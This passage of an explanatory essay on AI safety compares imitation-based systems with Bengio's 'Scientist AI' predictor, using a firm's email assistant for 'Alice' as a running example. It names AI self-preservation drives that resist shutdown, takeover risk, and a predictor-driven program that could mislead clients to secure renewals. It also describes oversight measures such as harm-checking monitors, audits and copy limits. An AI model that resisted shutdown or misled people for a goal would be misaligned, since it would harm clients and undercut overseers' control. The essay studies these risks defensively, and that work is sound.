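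Some replies question how severe the limit is. Information goes through a fixed number of layers in one pass, so a 100-layer network can carry out only about 100 learning steps in sequence. But a model that writes its reasoning down can read it again and continue from there, which removes that limit. The argument's author answers that a model with no concept of a matrix could no more understand its own notes on advanced algebra than it could a textbook. To test this, researchers could remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the model textbooks on the subject. The author predicts that it would fail to learn the material, but nobody seems to have tried the experiment.

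Another reply is that the problem lies in the fixed weights rather than in imitation. Engineers could build a system that updates its weights while in use, and train it so that those updates change its behaviour the way experience changes a person's. The whole system would still be trained only to imitate, but part of what it imitated would be learning. The person who made the original argument accepts that this could work in principle if engineers already had a suitable family of learning algorithms, one of which matched the way people learn, but they do not yet have one.

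Published experiments on imitating a learner have not settled whether the imitator can surpass the play it was trained on. One participant cited a study with a graph that seemed to show the imitator outperforming the learner it had copied, but later conceded that the graph did not show this, because the imitator had probably been trained on much more of the learner's progress than the graph included. A clearer test would train the imitator on only the early part of the learner's history and check whether it then beat the best play in that part.

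A firm that wants its system to keep learning may add another objective, such as reward for customer renewals. The argument that a good imitator would not seize power would then no longer apply to that system. Even without new learning, imitators could be powerful. A million copies of a capable person, working 100 times as fast, could do an enormous amount of research. But each copy would do 1,000 years of work in ten years. Nobody has lived that long, so there are no records of how a person would think by then.

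A critic in one discussion argued that a dangerous system would probably come before a safe imitator, because a system could become dangerous with only a rough understanding of people, while a safe imitator needs to copy their values accurately. The other side replied that taking over the world would also require a detailed understanding of how people plan and respond to deception. Neither side had measurements of how much data either system would need.

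### Explaining people instead of acting as them

Yoshua Bengio's team would avoid having the system act as anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents their design, called Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When several theories fit, the answers should reflect uncertainty about which is right. People could use the system for research, or to check another AI's proposed actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

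The earlier warehouse example shows how this differs from imitation. Alice's imitator treated its own promises as evidence that the product was in stock. A Scientist AI would ideally treat them as messages from software that hadn't called the warehouse, and estimate a 50% chance that the product was in stock. If the firm blocked any promise with more than a 10% chance of being false, it would send neither email.

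In its 2026 papers, the team keeps this separation between explaining and acting but focuses on how to train such a predictor. When human text is relabelled as a record of what someone wrote, the predictor has to judge separately whether a statement such as "the product is in stock" is true.

This design makes it easier to detect a false belief that an imitator would repeat, and it avoids giving the system a human character with a drive to survive. But its safety depends on how people use the answers. Suppose the firm asks which of 1,000 possible emails is most likely to secure a renewal, and a program sends the winner. Together, the program and the predictor then pursue renewals, perhaps less scrupulously than an imitation of Alice would. A check for harm could catch some of these emails, provided the firm had defined harm to include misleading a client.

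### One person or many, in few situations or many

When a system is trained on one person in few situations, as Alice's is, the main danger comes from gaps in the records. The firm should let the system answer only the kinds of threads it has seen, and send the rest to Alice. The firm can also show her situations that never came up, such as a refund request or a faulty product, and add her answers to the training data. Adding emails by other people in similar offices would help keep her preferences associated with her name.

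A practical way to ask when unsure is to train several predictors and consult Alice when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which similar methods made imitators more robust. They also mention a variant that keeps asking, once it has started, until its estimated error is well below the level that made it start. This variant asks more questions but interrupts the person less often. Agreement between predictors is weaker evidence that they are right if they all began as the same language model, since they may all make the same wrong guess where Alice's records have a gap.

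A system trained on records of one person in many situations has to guess less about that person and comes closer to having their preferences about the world. Choosing whom to imitate then resembles appointing someone to a powerful post. Institutions don't rely only on the good character of the people they appoint. They also use spending limits, independent audits and a second signature for decisions that are hard to reverse, and the same precautions make sense here. The second signature should not come from another copy of Alice, which would probably approve whatever the first one proposed. The firm should also limit the number of copies and their speed, because even a very rare lapse becomes likely over enough emails.

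A system trained on many people is unlikely to have one person's unusual aim in every context, but someone can prompt it to portray almost any of those people, so controlling its context is a safety measure. The firm should decide who can change the name at the top of a thread and which outside documents the system reads. It should also test the system under many names and in odd settings, as well as in its usual role. Labelling the AI-written training texts would help the system distinguish human authors from AI ones. Adding more people will not remove drives that nearly everyone shares, such as self-preservation, so the tests should include situations in which someone is about to switch the system off. If the firm puts Alice's name on every thread, the system's behaviour depends on how many sides of her appear in its training data, and the precautions for a system trained on one person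 also apply.
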